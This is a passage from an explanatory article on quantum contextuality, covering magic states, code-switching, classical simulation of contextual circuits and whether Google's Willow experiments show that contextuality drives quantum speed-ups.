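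| Hidden linear function problem | Circuit depth | Conjectured at 105 qubits | Yes, on an ordinary computer |
| Random circuit sampling on Willow | Time | Estimated | Only indirectly, by extrapolation |
| Quantum Echoes | Time | Estimated | Exactly up to 40 qubits; at 65, only with another quantum computer |
| IBM and Chicago, ring version | Time | Estimated | Only through a fidelity bound that assumes a type of noise |
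| Kretschmer and colleagues | Memory | Proved | Yes, on an ordinary computer |

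## Whether contextuality explains the power of quantum computers

Google suggests that contextuality "may power certain quantum algorithms". The University of Seville goes further in its statement in Europa Press' *Google y la Universidad de Sevilla demuestran a gran escala*, calling it the "magic ingredient" that drives quantum computing. In *Many-body contextuality and self-testing quantum matter via nonlocal games*, Hart, Stephen and colleagues (2025) also go further, calling it "responsible for quantum computational speedups" in two models of computation.

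The theorems behind these statements mostly show that certain types of quantum computer would lose their power without contextuality. They do not show that contextuality is enough to make a computer fast. Google's four experiments are counterexamples to that idea, because they all rely on contextuality but an ordinary computer can easily simulate them.

### Computing by measurement

In measurement-based quantum computing, the qubits start in a large entangled state, and the computation consists of measuring them one at a time. A classical control computer uses the input and earlier results to choose each measurement, then combines the results into an output. Budroni and colleagues find it natural to view this procedure as a contextuality experiment. It is not a Bell experiment, because the qubits are not far apart.

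In a 2013 paper, the physicist Robert Raussendorf considered a control computer that can only add bits mod 2. It cannot even calculate x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 if at least one of the two bits is 1. Any mod 2 sum of the input bits, with or without an extra 1, equals 1 for none, two or all of the four possible inputs, but OR equals 1 for three of them.

The three-player parity game shows how qubits can fill this gap. The control computer gives the first two players x₁ and x₂, and gives the third x₁ + x₂ (mod 2), so the possible questions are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Players who share a GHZ state give answers that add up to half the total of the questions (mod 2), which is 0 for 000 and 1 for the other three. The sum of the answers is therefore x₁ OR x₂, although the control computer has only done addition.

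If the answers were fixed in advance, each player's answer could depend only on that player's own bit, so it would have to be 0, 1, the bit itself or the opposite bit. Adding three such answers gives a sum of input bits, which agrees with OR for at most three of the four inputs. This is the game's classical limit of 75%. Raussendorf proved more generally that a computation of this type must be contextual if it gets a function right more often than the best sum of input bits does.

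Hart and colleagues apply a similar idea to games that use the states of error-correcting codes. To win, the players must jointly compute a function that depends on the code, and the classical limit depends on how far that function is from a simpler one.

In Raussendorf's example, contextuality lets a computer that can only add also compute OR, which is enough for it to do ordinary logic. This is a modest gain, because any real control computer can already do that. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a quantum computer with a normal control computer would be faster than a classical one.

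### Magic states

The second line of research concerns computers with error correction. Many error-correcting codes make Clifford gates fairly easy to protect from errors, but a computer that can run any quantum algorithm, known as a universal one, also needs a gate outside this set, such as the T gate. A magic state is a specially prepared qubit that supplies the missing gate. The one for the T gate is

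(|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)|1⟩)/√2.

Suppose the computer needs to apply a T gate to a data qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. It uses a CNOT gate to flip the magic qubit if the data qubit is in |1⟩, then measures Z on the magic qubit. If the readout is 0, the data qubit is now in the state α|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)β|1⟩, as a T gate would have left it. If the readout is 1, the data qubit has undergone a T gate in reverse, and an S gate corrects it. The measurement uses up the magic state in both cases.

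Magic states are noisy when first prepared, so the computer has to improve them before using them. In magic state distillation, it applies Clifford gates to several noisy copies, measures all but a few of the qubits, and keeps the rest only if the measurements give the required results. It can repeat this until the remaining states are nearly perfect.

Distillation cannot rescue every noisy state. For one qubit, a simple quantity identifies many of the hopeless cases:

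s = |⟨X⟩| + |⟨Y⟩| + |⟨Z⟩|.

The six states in which the result of measuring X, Y or Z is certain all have s = 1, and random mixtures of them have s ≤ 1. These mixtures are useless as magic states, because an ordinary computer can pick one of the six at random and simulate the Clifford circuit starting from it. The perfect magic state above has s = √2 ≈ 1.41, and noise lowers s.

Howard, Wallman and colleagues (2014), in *Contextuality supplies the magic for quantum computation*, proved that every qubit state with s above 1 is contextual. They add a second qubit, which can be in any state, and consider 30 yes–no tests. Each test asks whether the pair is in a particular state that Clifford gates can produce. Many of the tests exclude one another, so if the results were fixed and independent of context, at most 8 of the 30 could be "yes". In quantum theory, with the tests chosen to suit the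 state, the 30 probabilities of a "yes" add up to

8 + (s − 1)/2.

This exceeds 8 exactly when s exceeds 1, and is about 8.21 for the perfect magic state. Contextuality is therefore necessary for universal computing by this route, including with qubits.

The more striking half of the result applies only to systems whose number of levels is an odd prime, such as three-level qutrits. In these systems, a state is contextual under the same kind of measurements if and only if it lies outside the set known to be useless for distillation. This does not prove that contextuality is sufficient, because nobody has shown that distillation works for every state outside that set. *Contextuality in composite systems* (2021) still calls sufficiency a conjecture.

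### Contextuality in error-correcting codes

Code-switching is an alternative to magic states for getting the missing gate. Engineers prefer gates that act separately on each physical qubit, because these do not spread errors between qubits. The Eastin–Knill theorem shows that no single code can provide a universal set of such gates, but a computer can move its data back and forth between two codes that together provide one.

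In *Contextuality of Quantum Error-Correcting Codes*, Khu, Tanggara and colleagues (2025) studied the measurements that this requires. The team, from the Singaporean research agency A*STAR and the National University of Singapore, published the paper in *PRX Quantum* in January 2026. Codes detect errors by measuring products of Pauli operators on the physical qubits. Some codes contain gauge qubits, which are encoded qubits that hold no data. Fixing the gauge qubits' Z values gives one code and fixing their X values gives another, so a computer can switch between the two codes by measuring those values.

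Khu and colleagues proved that a code's error checks are contextual if and only if the code has at least two gauge qubits. The magic square shows why two are enough. With two gauge qubits, the checks include X and Z on each. Multiplying compatible results gives XX, ZZ, XZ and ZX, and multiplying compatible pairs of those gives YY. These are the nine entries in Google's table, apart from two minus signs. With a single gauge qubit, the only incompatible checks are one X and one Z, and assigning fixed results to the checks causes no contradiction.

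By this criterion, the nine-qubit Bacon–Shor code is contextual because it has four gauge qubits, while a six-qubit code with one gauge qubit is not. Switching between the 7-qubit Steane code and the 15-qubit Reed–Muller code, a standard way to get a universal set of gates, is also contextual. Khu and colleagues also proved that, under what they call mild assumptions, any universal code-switching scheme needs at least three gauge qubits and so must be contextual.

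In the Centre for Quantum Technologies' *New role discovered for contextuality in quantum error correction* (2026), the researchers describe this as a possible "litmus test" for new schemes. The article also quotes a commentary in *Physics* magazine that praises the work for linking contextuality "directly to the structure of practical fault-tolerant codes".

Codes without gauge qubits, including the widely used surface code, are noncontextual by Khu and colleagues' criterion. A computer that uses the surface code can still become universal with magic states, and the contextuality then comes from those states instead of the error checks. Physics World's *The weirdness of quantum contextuality is not a bug* therefore goes too far in calling contextuality a built-in feature of any code that can support universal computation.

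### Contextual circuits that are easy to simulate

A quantum computer can also pass the contextuality test without being powerful. The Bacon–Shor checks are contextual for every state of the qubits, but they are only Pauli measurements, which an ordinary computer can simulate.

In theory, two qubits score 6 on the magic square inequality even if their state is completely random, and a random state is useless for distillation. This is the main difficulty with explaining quantum speed through contextuality. Howard and colleagues raised the problem and concluded that, for qubits, the presence of contextuality alone cannot be enough for universal computing.

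It may seem odd that an ordinary computer can imitate contextual measurements at all. The Kochen–Specker theorem rules out fixed results that ignore the context, but a program can decide each result when the measurement happens. Suppose it simulates column 3 of the magic square, starting from |00⟩:

1. Z is certain to give +1 on both qubits, so the program reports +1 for ZZ.
2. XX is not certain, so the program tosses a coin and gets, say, −1. It now records that ZZ is +1 and XX is −1, and deletes the individual Z values, which are no longer certain.
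3. YY always equals −1 times the product of ZZ and XX, so the program reports +1.

The column multiplies to −1, as it should. The program succeeds because it keeps a record of earlier measurements, which takes memory. In 2018 Angela Karanjai, Joel Wallman and Stephen Bartlett proved that contextuality forces any simulation of Pauli measurements on n qubits to use memory that grows at least as fast as n². The standard simulation method matches this bound up to a constant factor. Contextuality therefore increases the memory a classical computer needs, but simulating Clifford circuits on 105 qubits still takes only a few kilobytes. An exponential speed-up would require the classical resources needed to grow far faster than n².

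### Which contextuality counts

Many theorists respond by distinguishing two types of contextuality. The magic square's contextuality is state-independent, meaning every state shows it. Contextuality is state-dependent if only some states show it under the available measurements, and this type could single out magic states.

In systems with an odd prime number of levels, Pauli measurements never produce state-independent contextuality, which is why Howard and colleagues found such a close match there. For qubits, restricting the measurements can give a similar result. *Contextuality as a resource for models of quantum computation on qubits* (2016) identifies schemes in which contextuality must come from the magic states and is necessary for universal computing.

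Suppose a computer can only make Pauli measurements on individual qubits. It can calculate XX or ZZ from the individual results, but not both in one run, so it cannot test column 3 of the magic square. It cannot test row 3 for the same reason. Fixed values can satisfy the other four contexts, so any contextuality must come from the state. More generally, *Contextuality in composite systems* shows that measurements on several qubits can produce state-independent contextuality only if some of them are entangled measurements, such as measuring XX and ZZ together.

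This preserves the theorem but makes the explanation less general. Error-corrected computers routinely measure products such as XX and ZZ, so whether contextuality counts as the resource depends on which operations the theorist treats as free. The 2016 paper acknowledges that contextuality of magic states cannot be the resource in every scheme with qubits.

*Logical paradoxes in quantum computation* (de Silva, 2017) changes the definition, focusing on strong contextuality, in which every list of fixed measurement results includes some combination of outcomes that can never occur. The three-qubit GHZ example is strongly contextual. De Silva found large families of strongly contextual magic states that supply the gates needed for universal quantum computing.

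On its own, though, this definition doesn't solve the problem for qubits, because the magic square is strongly contextual in every state. Spekkens's definition doesn't either, because it counts even a single qubit as contextual, and a single qubit is trivial to simulate. Howard and colleagues left open whether a better definition or measure of contextuality would track quantum speed-ups more closely.

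### Entanglement, magic and interference

The rival explanations have similar gaps. Entanglement is the most familiar, but Clifford circuits can create an entangled GHZ state of any size, and an ordinary computer can simulate those circuits efficiently. Howard and colleagues also cite work showing that an exponential speed-up does not require a large amount of entanglement.

"Magic" is the property of quantum states that Clifford circuits cannot produce. It is a better candidate, because the standard simulation of Clifford circuits stops working when T gates are added, and known extensions of it take exponentially longer as the number of T gates grows. But magic isn't sufficient either, because a classical computer can simulate 105 magic states separately if they are never entangled with one another. The first IBM and Chicago circuit also had plenty of magic, but too little entanglement along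 its chain to prevent a classical simulation.

Google Research's *A verifiable quantum advantage* attributes the difficulty of simulating the Quantum Echoes experiment classically to interference among many qubits. But interference alone does not make a circuit hard to simulate, since it also produces the right answers in the hidden linear function problem, whose quantum circuit is easy to simulate. Quantum Echoes also needs its non-Clifford gates to be hard for classical computers.

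These explanations overlap. Howard and colleagues proved, for instance, that any qubit state with magic is also contextual. No single property seems likely to be the source of quantum speed, because a circuit can have plenty of one and still be easy to simulate if it lacks another.

### What Willow's results add

The hidden linear function problem is the best support for Google's claim about "certain quantum algorithms". Contextuality explains why shallow quantum circuits can solve this problem when shallow classical circuits cannot, because the proof of that difference relies on a nonlocal game. Willow's results show that much of this performance persists despite noise on 105 qubits, although the classical limit at that size is a conjecture.

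The experiments cannot establish whether contextuality makes quantum computers faster, because Willow performs none of the four tasks faster than an ordinary computer. They also do not isolate contextuality from other properties. In the parity game, for example, errors reduce the players' winning rate and the quality of their entanglement together, so we cannot determine from the decline with size which of the two matters more.

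A more relevant experiment would measure the contextuality of magic states. *Twenty years of quantum contextuality at USTC* (2022) describes work of this type that compared how noise affected the contextuality of protected and unprotected qutrits. Howard and colleagues' test for qubits needs only two qubits. Researchers could add noise to a magic state and check whether its contextuality disappears at the predicted point, but this would test a necessary condition for universal computing, not whether contextuality causes a speed-up.

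Kumar and colleagues write in their preprint that "some studies suggest" contextuality could be the key resource, and that its role in computations with many qubits "remains poorly understood". New Scientist's *A strange kind of quantumness may be key to quantum computers' success* was less cautious and presented the experiments as evidence that contextuality may be a crucial ingredient in Willow's computing power. It compared the hidden linear function algorithm to finding a needle in a haystack in the same number of steps, however large the haystack. The algorithm's number of layers does stay the same, but each layer needs more gates as the problem grows.

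New Scientist also consulted university researchers, including Daniel Lidar of the University of Southern California, according to USC Viterbi (2026). Quantum Campus' *Argonne details Intel's Tunnel Falls chip in Nature Communications* reports that the main limitation they discussed was the relatively small number of qubits. Chip.pl's *Kontekstowość kwantowa od Google robi furorę. Willow pokonuje klasyczne maszyny* (2026) reports that the 2018 proof assumes more qubits and fewer errors than Willow has. Both are fair objections to the claim about circuit depth, but a larger chip running the same tasks would make no difference to the question of speed.
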